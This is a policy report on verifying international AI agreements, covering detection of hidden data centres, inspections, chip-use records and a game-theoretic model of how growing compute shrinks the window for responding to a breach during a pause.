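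Satellite images can reveal a large data centre by its cooling equipment. A set of 10,000 H100-equivalents would fit in a building of only 2,000 square metres but give off about 10 megawatts of heat, and few buildings that small have cooling towers. A facility a tenth of that size can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on one open study of automatic detection, in which the software found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that. They acknowledge that one study can't establish the smallest facility that an intelligence agency could find.

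Whether this limit matters depends on how much training the agreement allows. Koopmanschap and Barten list proposals to prohibit training runs above thresholds ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The table uses the same training formula as before, with 40 per cent utilisation.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Can satellites identify an unconcealed site? | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
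|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Yes | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Usually | 3 days | 289 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Doubtful | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | No | 289 days | 79 years |

A facility too small for satellites to identify would take years to exceed a limit of 10²⁶ operations, but could exceed a limit of 10²⁴ in a month. As algorithms improve, members would have to lower the limit to keep the same capability out of reach, so the agreement would become harder to enforce.

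Electricity records have a similar weakness. Data centres draw nearly constant power, but so do cryptocurrency mines, cold stores and many factories. The United States alone has at least 137 large cryptocurrency mining sites. Outsiders also need the electricity company's cooperation to get good records, and a government breaking an agreement could block that cooperation.

Deliberate concealment makes facilities of every size harder to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding the larger ones would be difficult. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that an underwater site could support training on 100,000 H100-equivalents, but only under demanding conditions. Such a site would be much harder to detect once built, so the best chance of finding it would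 come during construction. An ordinary industrial building would be easier to disguise, because deliveries and staff there attract little attention.

Imagery is still useful for checking what builders report. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared announcements about sites in Memphis and the United Arab Emirates with satellite images and found that the two did not always match. But images don't show who is using a data centre. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI warns that even a perfect analysis of a site may not reveal this, because some rental deals are secret.

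### Checking what a declared data centre does

On-site inspection needs the least new technology. *Summary*, a 2026 update by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) on the work of Scher and Thiergart, who both work there, says inspectors could count chips, look for tampering and install cameras almost immediately. (MIRI believes that building powerful AI under current conditions would probably kill everyone.) A camera could reveal within hours that chips had been removed, while an inspector might not notice until the next visit. Neither cameras nor inspectors can see what the chips are calculating.

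Limits on network connections would make some forbidden work impractical even if inspectors couldn't see it. Chips that train a model together have to exchange large amounts of data, while a chip answering users' questions sends out little more than text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections within each group and very slow ones between them. One group working alone would need about 62 years to perform 10²⁶ operations. To train faster, the violator would first have to change the network, which would add to the lead time, and cameras or tamper-evident seals could expose the change before the run began.

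Network limits could also slow the theft of models. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* calculates that copying a model with 70 billion weights over a connection of 5 kilobits a second would take more than three years. But network limits would obstruct some permitted research, and they would work less well if developers learned to train with less communication. They would do little to enforce a low limit on computation, since a single group of 128 chips could complete 10²⁴ operations in under eight months.

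Records of chip use come closest to showing the breach itself. Security features inside a chip could record what it runs, or separate devices could record the data passing between chips. A data centre could then send inspectors a cryptographic commitment, a short code that fixes the contents of a record without revealing them. If the owner later altered the record, it would no longer match the code. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes checking the full records in a neutral data centre built and secured by both sides, so that neither can copy the other's secrets.

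Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every chip. If a violator uses 1 per cent of a country's declared chips for a forbidden training run, and inspectors examine the records of 300 chips chosen at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one chip used in the run is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. If the violator uses only 0.1 per cent, inspectors have to examine about 3,000 chips for the same chance. This assumes that the records are genuine and that inspectors can recognise forbidden training from them.

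Inspectors can test whether a training record is genuine by repeating part of the training it describes. They start from a saved copy of the weights, apply the declared data and method, and see whether they get the next saved copy. The results may differ slightly because of variations in how the hardware calculates, so inspectors have to allow some error, but not enough to conceal cheating. They also need chips that both sides trust.

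A matching result shows that the declared work took place, but the owner may have done other work as well. Inspectors therefore have to account for all the available computing time. If they could account for 95 per cent of what a 100,000-chip site could do, a violator hiding a run in the other 5 per cent would need about 19 months for 10²⁶ operations, instead of the 29 days it would take using the whole site. At a site with 1.1 million chips, the same run would take under two months in the unaccounted 5 per cent. As data centres grow, the accounting has to become more precise to give the same warning.

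The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes a scheme in which developers would notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model. Companies that rent out computing power would check the notification before giving developers access. This check could stop a private developer from training without notice, but not a government that owns its data centres.

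### What people know

An employee might reveal a secret project while officials are still planning it, before any chips are moved. Whistleblower programmes and interviews can cover any kind of breach and need no new equipment. Wasil and colleagues recommend regular in-person interviews, because a government could prevent employees from contacting inspectors on their own.

It is impossible to predict when a leak will reveal a breach, as the late discovery of the Soviet biological weapons programme shows. Baker and colleagues note that the chance of a leak depends on how many people take part and how loyal they are. AI that automates more of the work could make leaks a less reliable way to detect breaches, since a secret project would need fewer people.

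### How soon each method could give a warning

Research on verification has focused much more on whether a breach can be detected than on how quickly. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief gives no detection time, and Koopmanschap and Barten estimate how large a facility has to be for others to find it but not how long this would take. Wasil and colleagues want "early" detection, defined as before the violator has gained any meaningful advantage, but they do not specify a time. The times in the table are therefore judgements based on how each method works.

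| Method | What it observes | When the signal appears | How soon it could arrive | Does it work today? | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventories and supply-chain records | Where chips are and who owns them | When the violator obtains or diverts chips | Months before training | Partly, because many chips are untraced | Chips hidden before tracking began |
| Satellite and power data | Buildings, cooling and electricity use | During construction, or when the site starts running | Weeks to months after work begins | Yes, for unconcealed sites above about 10 MW | Small or disguised sites, and misuse of declared ones |
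| On-site inspection | The number and arrangement of chips | When someone moves or reconnects chips | Hours with cameras, otherwise at the next visit | Yes, if the state allows access | What the chips calculate |
| Network limits | Data passing between groups of chips | When the violator tries to remove the limit | Hours to days | Not yet, but the changes needed are small | Small runs and methods that need little communication |
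| Records or attestations of chip use | What the chips calculate | During training | Minutes to months, depending on when the state must release them | Partly, but not securely against a state | Undeclared chips and forged records |
| Re-running declared training | Whether the records are true | During or after training | Days to weeks after the records arrive | Not between rivals, because they lack a trusted data centre | Work hidden within the margin of error |
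| Interviews and whistleblowers | What staff know | At any step | Days to years | Yes | Small and loyal teams |

The detection methods that could work soonest are better at finding new facilities than at catching misuse of existing ones. For an agreement between the United States and China, catching misuse matters more, because either country could break out from its existing data centres in about three months. Until better instruments are ready, the agreement would have to depend on inspectors with continuous access, or on switching off some of the chips and checking that they stay off.

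Harack and colleagues are more optimistic about the longer term, even though they make assumptions that would make verification harder. They assume that developers can train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms may improve rapidly, that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to regulate even that work. They conclude that governments can't yet verify detailed rules about what data centres compute, but could within a few years if they make a serious effort. Detailed rules for AI in weapons would remain very hard to verify.

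Scher and Thiergart also assume that the violator is a well-resourced state, but they take strong political support for verification as given. They find that most of the methods they studied need years of research, although physical access can often substitute for missing technology. Their conclusion that verification is probably feasible is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, because a government may be least willing to admit inspectors when no technical alternative exists.

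Estimates of when the instruments could be ready vary widely. Harack and colleagues think companies might design and install devices outside the chips in as little as several months, while new features inside chips would take several years to reach enough data centres. Scher and Thiergart allow up to two years to design and test one kind of secure device, not counting the time to fit it to existing chips. The experts consulted by the UN Scientific Advisory Board disagreed even more. The most optimistic thought that hardware checks between states would take two years and tens of millions of dollars to reach production at scale, and the most pessimistic thought them impossible. The estimates probably differ partly because they assume different standards, since a device that records chip activity is much easier to build than one that a hostile government cannot deceive.

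### Why better monitoring may not make agreement easier

Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, says better instruments might not be enough. In his example, the United States and China must declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them, but neither has to stop. He expects both to accept this only if neither thinks a temporary lead would become permanent, since a country that expects to win a decisive advantage has little reason to warn its rival.

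Even if both sides want warning, access that reveals a breach can also reveal secrets, a problem that Coe and Vaynman found throughout arms control. An inspector who checks the size of a training run might also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its chips, which sites do military work, and how a company organises its research. Better analysis makes this worse, because software that finds suspicious patterns in power records can also reveal a laboratory's development schedule. A government also has to consider what its rival's future software might extract from data collected today.

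Officials who fear spying will restrict what inspectors see, leaving more doubt about compliance. Their counterparts will then demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. Daley calls this a feedback loop and argues that a technically stronger monitor can reduce the chance of an agreement.

Politicians also have to decide how much doubt is acceptable. Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, in which opponents of a test ban argued that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The danger was real, but how much it mattered depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents chose assumptions that made cheating look easy, while supporters emphasised how hard it would be. Daley expects similar arguments over AI, with some people presenting every imaginable way of cheating as proof that an agreement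 cannot work.

He explains why better sensors don't automatically lead to treaties, but the loop is not inevitable. It depends on how closely evidence of compliance is tied to other secrets, and engineers can sometimes separate the two. Harack and colleagues give the example of power measurements. Readings taken a thousand times a second can leak the data a chip is processing. Total power use over a longer period can't leak that data in the same way, but it still helps inspectors estimate how much calculation took place.

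Daley calls this separation "filterability". He wants inspectors to receive only what they need to judge compliance, and the inspected country to be able to check what they collected and kept. He also proposes that both sides test the instruments together before their negotiating positions become fixed. Independent experts would try to defeat the instruments and publish how much uncertainty remains. As a precedent, he cites a group of scientists who spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the nuclear test ban's verification system. AI changes too quickly for that timetable, so he suggests short rounds of testing that could start unofficially.

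Only parts of a system for monitoring AI agreements exist. Daley cites research that measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but notes that this research does not show a whole monitoring system could withstand a hostile state. Some recent chips can keep each side's data hidden while running code that both sides have reviewed, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that this protection is probably not secure against everything a state could do.

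### Finding the breach before anyone copies the model

Timing would matter even if inspectors detected every breach. Daley writes that a monitoring system which discovers a forbidden training run only after the violator has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". While training continues, other governments can demand that the operator cut the power, and stopping the run leaves the violator with an unfinished model. Once the run is over, the violator can send copies of the weights elsewhere within hours. Shutting down the data centre would then not stop those copies from being used or developed further.

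The response a breach calls for depends on when it is discovered. If inspectors are on site and can order a shutdown, they might stop an unfinished training run within a day. Deleting copies of a finished model from unknown locations could take months and might be impossible.

This is why Daley wants data centres to report continuously during training. He also proposes a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and penalties agreed in advance that start with extra inspections and can lead to a loss of market access.

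Governments may resist continuous reporting for the same reason they resist inspectors. Harack and colleagues expect the inspecting side to want short reporting delays and the inspected side to prefer long ones, because holding data back reduces the security risk. The agreement itself can therefore delay detection further. If it lets a country hold its records for 60 days, a violator with 100,000 chips could finish a 29-day run a month before inspectors see the first record. The violator would need about another month to get the model ready for use, but it could already have copied the weights.

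## A model of an AI pause with a shrinking response window

The time available to detect and respond to a breach of an AI agreement can shrink even while everyone complies. A pause on training more capable models does not necessarily stop companies from building data centres, and every chip they add would let a secret programme catch up a little sooner. Inspections that are fast enough when governments sign the agreement may be too slow two years later.

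Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has modelled a 36-month agreement between a leader and a follower to stop making their AI more capable. Both continue safety research and keep adding compute, and either could cheat. In the main example, the agreement is worth the cost of monitoring it until month 18.9. The inputs are illustrative, so this date is not a forecast of how long a treaty would last. The working paper is more useful for showing how lead time, the cost of monitoring and the temptation to cheat affect one another.

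### Why a follower slows down as it catches up

A follower slows down once the leader halts, because it has been using the leader's methods and training its models on the outputs of the leader's models. As the gap closes, the follower has less left to learn from the leader.

Gan writes the follower's speed as a + δG. Here a is the speed of its own research, G is the gap in capability, and δ is the share of the gap that it closes each month by learning from the leader. If the gap is G₀ when the leader halts, the follower catches up after

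T* = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ months, where u = δG₀ ÷ a.

The ratio u compares what the follower is learning from the leader with what it is discovering for itself. The original lag is G₀ ÷ (a + δG₀) months, so

catch-up time ÷ lag = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u.

If the follower learns almost nothing from the leader, u is close to 0 and catching up takes as long as the lag. Catching up takes twice as long as the lag when u is about 3.9, which means that 80 per cent of the follower's progress comes from the leader. The table shows this second case for a six-month lag. One unit is the progress the follower makes in a month at its starting speed.

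| Months since the leader halted | Remaining gap (units) | Follower's speed (units per month) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.45 |
| 9 | 0.7 | 0.30 |
| 12 | 0 | 0.20 |

The follower covers more than two thirds of the distance in the first six months and the rest in the next six. In Gan's full model, research also speeds up as compute grows and AI models improve. Fitted to the same lag and catch-up time, the full model gives almost the same result, with the follower closing 10.6 per cent of the gap each month by learning and getting 81 per cent of its initial progress from the leader.

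The 81 per cent figure is inferred rather than measured. It follows from two judgements in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for American regulation by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts. The group put the American lead over China at 4 to 8 months and guessed that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. With a 12-month catch-up time, a 4-month lead would mean that 94 per cent of the follower's progress comes from the leader, and an 8-month lead would mean 58 per cent.

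If much of the follower's progress comes from the leader, the leader can gain time by protecting its methods. Halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader extends the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9 months. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter, as chip export restrictions might, extends it to only 13.5 months.

### How growing compute shortens the window

In Gan's main example, compute doubles every six months, and quadrupling the compute spent on research doubles its speed. If the follower starts cheating a year into the pause, its own research goes twice as fast as it would have at the beginning. If it starts after two years, its research goes four times as fast. What it can learn from the leader stays the same, because the leader's models haven't changed.

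In the simple formula, doubling a halves u, which reduces the catch-up time from 12 months to 8.2. Doubling a again reduces it to 5.1 months. The full model gives a catch-up time of 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 after two. The response window is the catch-up time minus the leader's restart time, which the main example sets at zero.

A fixed inspection standard can therefore stop working. A system that detects every breach within ten months is good enough at the start of the pause. If the follower starts cheating at month 12, the same system detects the breach more than a month after the follower has overtaken the leader. Test scores would not reveal the problem, since both countries' models would be exactly as capable as before. In Powell's account of preventive war, by contrast, power itself shifts from one state to the other.

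The assumed growth rate is plausible but fairly high. It matches the fourfold annual growth that Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI's computing power, but worldwide capacity has grown only about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI's chip production data. If total compute doubled every nine months, as quarterly chip sales now do, the simple formula would give a window of about 7 months after two years, instead of 5.1.

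Gan may also underestimate how much extra compute speeds up research. He assumes that ten times more compute makes research about 3.2 times as fast. The AI Futures Project estimates about five times as fast, which would leave a window of only 3.4 months after two years with a six-month doubling time.

*Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, by the research organisation Forethought, applies that estimate to a much longer pause. It responds to Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for an agreement between the United States and China, in which compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. A burst of AI progress that would once have taken a year could take two weeks if the agreement collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040. The AI Futures Project also warns that compute kept out of AI development could make progress very fast once an agreement dissolves.

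Under Plan A, researchers could also publish algorithms that nobody yet had permission to use, and a violator could adopt them all at once. Gan's calculation leaves out this danger. Better algorithms would raise *a* in his formula, as more chips do, so the window would shrink faster than he calculates.

Forethought leans towards pausing hardware first and letting software improve slowly. If neither country added chips, the catch-up time in Gan's model would stay constant throughout the pause. Governments could also change their minds more easily, since they can build chip factories later but would find it very hard to persuade anyone to destroy existing ones.

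However, new software can leak to secret projects more easily than new hardware. Making AI more capable by giving it more compute may also be safer, because developers could keep using models whose reasoning people can read. Forethought does not claim to know which approach is safer overall.

### What it takes to deter a secret breakout

A long enough window makes a timely response possible, but each country must also prefer to comply. In Gan's game, the two countries first agree on how intensively to monitor each other, and each pays its share. They then simultaneously decide whether to comply or secretly advance. If only one cheats, the other may find out in time and can then restart its own programme or keep waiting.

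The value of each outcome depends on the chance of avoiding an AI catastrophe, what a country wins if it survives, and costs. Survival is worth 1 and full strategic control is worth 4. The countries expect to share control equally unless one breaks out alone.

| Outcome for one country | Symbol | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both comply | C | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It breaks out and its rival does not answer | T | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
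| Both race | R | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival advances | S | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

The first number in each calculation is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, which falls from 90 per cent to 60 per cent as more countries advance. The last is the cost of developing AI (0.8) or of pausing (0.2). Without monitoring, a country does better by advancing, whether its rival pauses (3.2 rather than 2.5) or advances (1.0 rather than 0.6). Both therefore advance and get 1.0, although both would prefer the 2.5 they would get if both paused.

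Monitoring changes this by making it likelier that the rival answers a breakout. Suppose that evidence of a breach arrives at random, at an average rate of m findings a month, and that the response window is w months. The chance that nothing arrives in time is e^(−mw). A cheat then receives T with that probability and R otherwise, so a country complies if

C ≥ e^(−mw) × T + (1 − e^(−mw)) × R.

Subtracting R from both sides gives

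C − R ≥ e^(−mw) × (T − R),

and taking logarithms gives the least monitoring that deters a breakout:

m ≥ ln[(T − R) ÷ (C − R)] ÷ w.

With these values the logarithm is ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5), or 0.383. A 12-month window therefore needs 0.032 findings a month, and a 6-month window would need twice as many.

The calculation assumes that the other country restarts when it finds a breach. In the example it would, because racing is worth 1.0 to it and waiting is worth 0.6.

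Monitoring costs each country 27 for each unit of m, and neither will pay more than it gains by cooperating instead of racing. So 27m can be at most C − R, which is 1.5, and m can be at most 0.0556. The shortest window in which both conditions hold is

w = 0.383 ÷ 0.0556 = 6.89 months.

If the response window is shorter than a certain minimum, the monitoring needed to prevent cheating costs more than the agreement is worth. Even when the window is long enough, the countries may race, because each does better by cheating if it expects the other to cheat.

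Deterrence here means only that cheating brings no gain on average. At the threshold, a breakout has a 68 per cent chance (1.5 ÷ 2.2) of going unanswered, and the remaining 32 per cent chance of a race is just enough to reduce the expected gain to zero. At the start of the pause, the average wait for a finding is about 31 months, far longer than the 12 months the follower needs. A government that cared slightly more about winning, or enjoyed taking risks, might cheat anyway and would probably succeed.

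Most governments would want much better protection, but the countries in this example can't afford it. To cut the chance of a successful breakout to 10 per cent, each would have to spend 5.2 on monitoring, more than three times what it gains from the agreement. If each spent its whole gain of 1.5, an attempt at the start of the pause would still have a 51 per cent chance of success.

The response in the game is also mild. A country caught cheating in time ends up in the same race it would have faced with no agreement, much like the violator Iklé described, who faces only restorative measures. If penalties instead reduced the cheating country's payoff from 1.0 to 0, without lowering the payoff of the country imposing them, the shortest workable window would fall to 4.4 months and the agreement could last until about month 30. The penalties would make cheating less attractive but no harder,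 so a government that cheated anyway would still have a good chance of success.

### When the agreement stops being worth its cost

As the response window shrinks, the countries need more frequent findings, which raises the cost of monitoring. A race is worth 1.0 to each country, so cooperation must be worth at least 1.0 to each after it has paid for monitoring.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Monitoring bill | Value of cooperation after the bill |
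|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

The response window shrinks to 6.89 months at month 18.9. At month 24, inspectors could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than pay for them. Growth in compute causes most of the shrinkage. If compute doubled every three months instead of six, cooperation would fail after month 10.9.

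The date is also very sensitive to the cost of monitoring and to how quickly the other country can respond. The next table gives the last month in which both countries would still cooperate.

| Cost per unit of monitoring | Immediate response | One-month delay | Two-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.5 (half) | 31.8 | 30.6 | 25.4 |
| 27 (main example) | 18.9 | 14.8 | 10.9 |
| 54 (double) | Never | Never | Never |

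With double the cost, the shortest workable window is 13.8 months, longer than the 12 months available at the start. With half the cost and no delay, cooperation lasts until the follower no longer has time to catch up before the leader restarts on schedule at the end of the 36-month pause.

At the original cost, each month of delay shortens the agreement by about four months. The delay includes time a government spends arguing about the evidence, so a two-month dispute would shorten the agreement by about eight months. American officials were still disputing the legal status of the Krasnoyarsk radar five years after finding it.

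The countries could also make cooperation more valuable. In Gan's simulations, the chance of catastrophe during and after a 36-month pause falls by 32 per cent if the follower commits to as much safety research as the leader. The same reduction would lower the 10 per cent risk in the game to 6.8 per cent. Cooperation is then worth 2.6 instead of 2.5, the shortest workable window falls to 5.44 months, and the agreement lasts until month 25.5.

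A small reduction in risk produces this large gain because it makes breaking out less tempting by comparison and makes both countries willing to pay more for monitoring. Some gain would remain even if checking the safety research raised monitoring costs by up to 27 per cent.

This depends on safety research not making the models more capable. If the follower could use its safety work to advance, the same commitment would shorten the window. The AI Futures Project expects regulators to find it very hard to tell safety research from capability research, since most projects mix them. It would require developers to publish their safety research, so that a company gains little by hiding capability work in it. But between countries, publication could also help the follower learn from the leader.

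### Rivals that start closer together

The main example has an unusually weak follower. Its own research is 13 per cent as fast as the leader's, which is the speed the leader would reach with 1.7 per cent of its compute, and it keeps up by learning from the leader. In Plan A's scenario, according to Forethought, China has about a tenth as much compute as the United States before the agreement. If China used its chips as efficiently as the United States, its own research would be about 32 per cent as fast.

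That difference could shorten the agreement by more than half. Gan tests followers that remain six months behind but rely more on their own research. If that research is 27 per cent as fast as the leader's, cooperation fails after month 8.0, and if it is 42 per cent as fast, after month 2.5. China's figure would fall between these two. China might use its chips less efficiently, which would make cooperation last longer, but the estimate is a reason to doubt that 18.9 months describes the present gap between the two countries.

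| How the rivals compare | Window at the start (months) | Window at month 24 | Last month of cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 12.0 | 5.74 | 18.9 |
| Follower's own research is 27% as fast | 9.1 | 3.55 | 8.0 |
| Follower's own research is 42% as fast | 7.6 | 2.60 | 2.5 |
| Follower has equal compute but is 6 months behind | 4.4 | 1.22 | Never |
| Equal rivals, if a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.0 | 3.86 | 12.4 |
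| Equal rivals, if a 6-month lead is decisive | 6.0 | 1.71 | Never |

A follower with as much compute as the leader doesn't need to learn from it, so it doesn't slow down as it catches up. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. Halving the unit cost would reduce the shortest workable window to 3.45 months, just enough for an agreement to begin.

Between countries with equally capable models, there is no gap to close. A cheat moves ahead immediately, so the question is how far ahead it must get before the other country can no longer recover. Suppose it needs as much progress as a programme at full speed would make in its first 12 months. If it starts d months into the pause, it can cover that distance in

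12 × log₂(1 + 2^(−d/12)) months.

This gives 12 months at the start, 7.0 after one year and 3.9 after two. Cooperation fails after month 12.4.

A weakness of the main example is that it fixes the leader's own window at 12 months throughout. By the same formula, the follower should have less and less time to catch the leader cheating, because the leader is also adding chips. If a breakout by the leader is decisive after 12 months' worth of progress, the limit for the whole agreement falls from month 18.9 to month 12.4. It stays at month 18.9 only if the leader would need at least 15.5 months' worth of progress.

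Cooperation also becomes harder if one country expects to win a race. If both expect the leader to get 55 per cent of strategic control, the follower gains less from cooperating and has more reason to break out, so the agreement fails after month 10.8. At 60 per cent it fails after month 2.9. A leader that wants a long pause may therefore have to offer its rival more than the rival could expect from racing.

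### How much the dates depend on chosen values

Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and control. Changing them in his formulas greatly changes when cooperation fails. If strategic control is worth 8 instead of 4, the shortest workable window becomes 8.9 months and cooperation fails at about month 11. If governments think a race carries a 30 per cent risk of catastrophe instead of 40, the shortest window becomes 10.3 months and cooperation fails before month 6. Leaders' beliefs about the danger may therefore matter as much as how fast they build data centres.

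The model rests on the generous assumption that every finding is true, seen by both governments and undisputed. Real monitoring would produce false alarms, and a country that acted on one would end the pause for no reason. With a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm each month, the chance of at least one in 18 months would be about 17 per cent. A shrinking window would require more intensive monitoring, which could produce more false alarms and make a mistaken restart more likely.

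The model's monitoring cost covers money and other resources but not the security risk that Coe and Vaynman see in inspections. Even at the start of the pause, neither country would cooperate if monitoring cost more than 47 per unit. Adding a security risk equivalent to about three quarters of the resource cost would therefore prevent any agreement.

Overtaking the leader may not be decisive either. Suppose the follower starts cheating on the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months before restarting. The follower passes the leader's frozen models after 12 months, but then slows down because it has nobody to learn from. In Gan's simulation, the leader is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at month 39.6. Because it kept adding chips throughout the pause, it needs only 3.6 months after restarting to make progress that would have taken 18 months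 before the pause.

The follower's breakout is therefore decisive only if the follower can do something important with a temporary lead. Cyber operations or disrupting the leader's programme might qualify. If the outcome depends on who finishes first, this follower gains much less by cheating, and the main example exaggerates the danger from it. The correction would make little difference for a stronger follower that doesn't need the leader's ideas.

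Gan's simulations also give much more extreme risks than those in the game. They start from the AI Futures Project's example of a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe if one country develops AI at full speed. The chance rises to 80 per cent if two countries race and falls to 2.3 per cent with a 36-month mutual pause.

That reduction depends on the strong assumption that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's programme. For a 24-month pause, the chance of catastrophe is 7 per cent if it can and 79 per cent if it can't.

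Under the simulated risks, racing is so dangerous that a country that discovers cheating may prefer to do nothing. With an 80 per cent risk, racing is worth 0.2 × 3 − 0.8, or −0.2. Waiting is worth 0.2 × 1 − 0.2, or 0, even if the rival's programme is just as risky alone. The threat to restart is then not credible, and no amount of monitoring can deter a breakout.

Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, and the leader's threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. The response window has begun to shrink by then, so at the original monitoring cost, cooperation is possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. The game includes no explanation of how the countries would sustain the pause for the first six months.

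If full-speed development carries a 25 per cent risk instead of 75 per cent, a race carries a 28 per cent risk and the threat to restart is credible from the first day. But the countries then have less to gain from avoiding a race, so the agreement fails almost immediately, at month 0.1. Halving the cost of monitoring makes it last only until month 5.3.

Some of the factors the model omits could help an agreement. It covers only one round of decisions, but governments that expect to renew an agreement repeatedly have more to lose by cheating. Verification could also become cheaper, or investors could build fewer data centres once developers stopped training larger models. Choosing a treaty's length from these dates would still be unwise, because reasonable changes to the inputs can move the limit from almost three years to nothing.

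## Terms that buy time in proposed AI agreements

Gan's model limits what AI can do but lets both countries keep adding chips, so the response window shrinks. Negotiators could write the terms differently, and each of the main proposals mostly affects one part of the timeline.

| Term | What it mainly changes | How |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on training, chips and research | Lead time | A violator starts further from a dangerous model or works more slowly |
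| Declared sites, inspectors and advance approval | Detection delay | Unapproved work stands out sooner |
| Notice before withdrawal | Warning of an open departure | Other members can prepare before the limits end |
| Shared control of chips and agreed penalties | Response time | Governments settle the answer before a breach happens |

### Limits on training, chips and research

In November 2025 Scher and colleagues published a full draft of an agreement to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every cognitive task. The United States and China would lead it, and it might last for decades. It would ban new training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations and further training of existing models that uses more than 10²³. Permitted runs above 10²² operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

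The main limit is a third of the computation that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, which was near the state of the art in August 2025. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody can reliably predict what a new model can do.

Owners would also have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so this rule would affect few hobbyists. The table shows how long the largest unmonitored group would take to reach each limit. Scher and colleagues assume 50 per cent utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 does about twice as fast as 16-bit. The last column uses the more cautious assumptions from the earlier training formula.

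| Operations | What the draft requires above this level | Time, on the draft's assumptions | Time, on the earlier assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Approval and monitoring | 7.3 days | 18 days |
| 10²³ | No further training of existing models | 73 days | 6 months |
| 10²⁴ | No new training | 2 years | 5 years |

Training a new model in secret would take two years, which is a reasonable obstacle. The limit on existing models is much weaker, because someone with 16 unmonitored chips could take a published model and exceed the limit in under 11 weeks, provided the model fits in the chips' memory. Scher and colleagues say the number of unmonitored chips allowed might have to fall to 8, but that would only extend the time to 146 days, or about 21 weeks.

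Better algorithms would weaken both limits. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, then after two years 16 chips could train a model as capable as the forbidden one in 81 days. To keep the original two years, governments would have to reduce the unmonitored group from 16 chips to fewer than two. Eventually they would have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues think would be wrong even if it were possible.

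The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose models, ways to train across scattered sites, and more efficient AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. To enforce these restrictions, officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical. But ideas are much easier to hide than data centres, and tens of millions of people may know the basics.

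These limits do little to slow a government that already has large data centres. With 100,000 H100s, a training run could pass 10²⁴ operations in about seven hours. That run might not produce anything dangerous. The lead time that matters is how long it would take to get from the permitted models to superintelligence, which is unknown. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaving chips in place could make breakout too fast for others to stop. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues chose not to propose this because they expect monitoring to work and want people to keep using existing AI.

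The United States and China could stop the lead time from getting shorter by jointly limiting annual chip production, so that no member could build up a stock to use after leaving the agreement. This would remove the main reason the lead time shrinks in Gan's model.

### Reporting early enough to matter

Advance approval helps most at declared sites. A developer would have to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the computation before starting a large run, so inspectors could treat any unapproved large run as a breach without first working out its purpose.

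Under the draft agreement, members would update their chip registers every 90 days, which is as long as a breakout from a working data centre might take. They would also have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips, but a violator would ignore that rule. The draft therefore depends on continuous monitoring at each site for faster warning.

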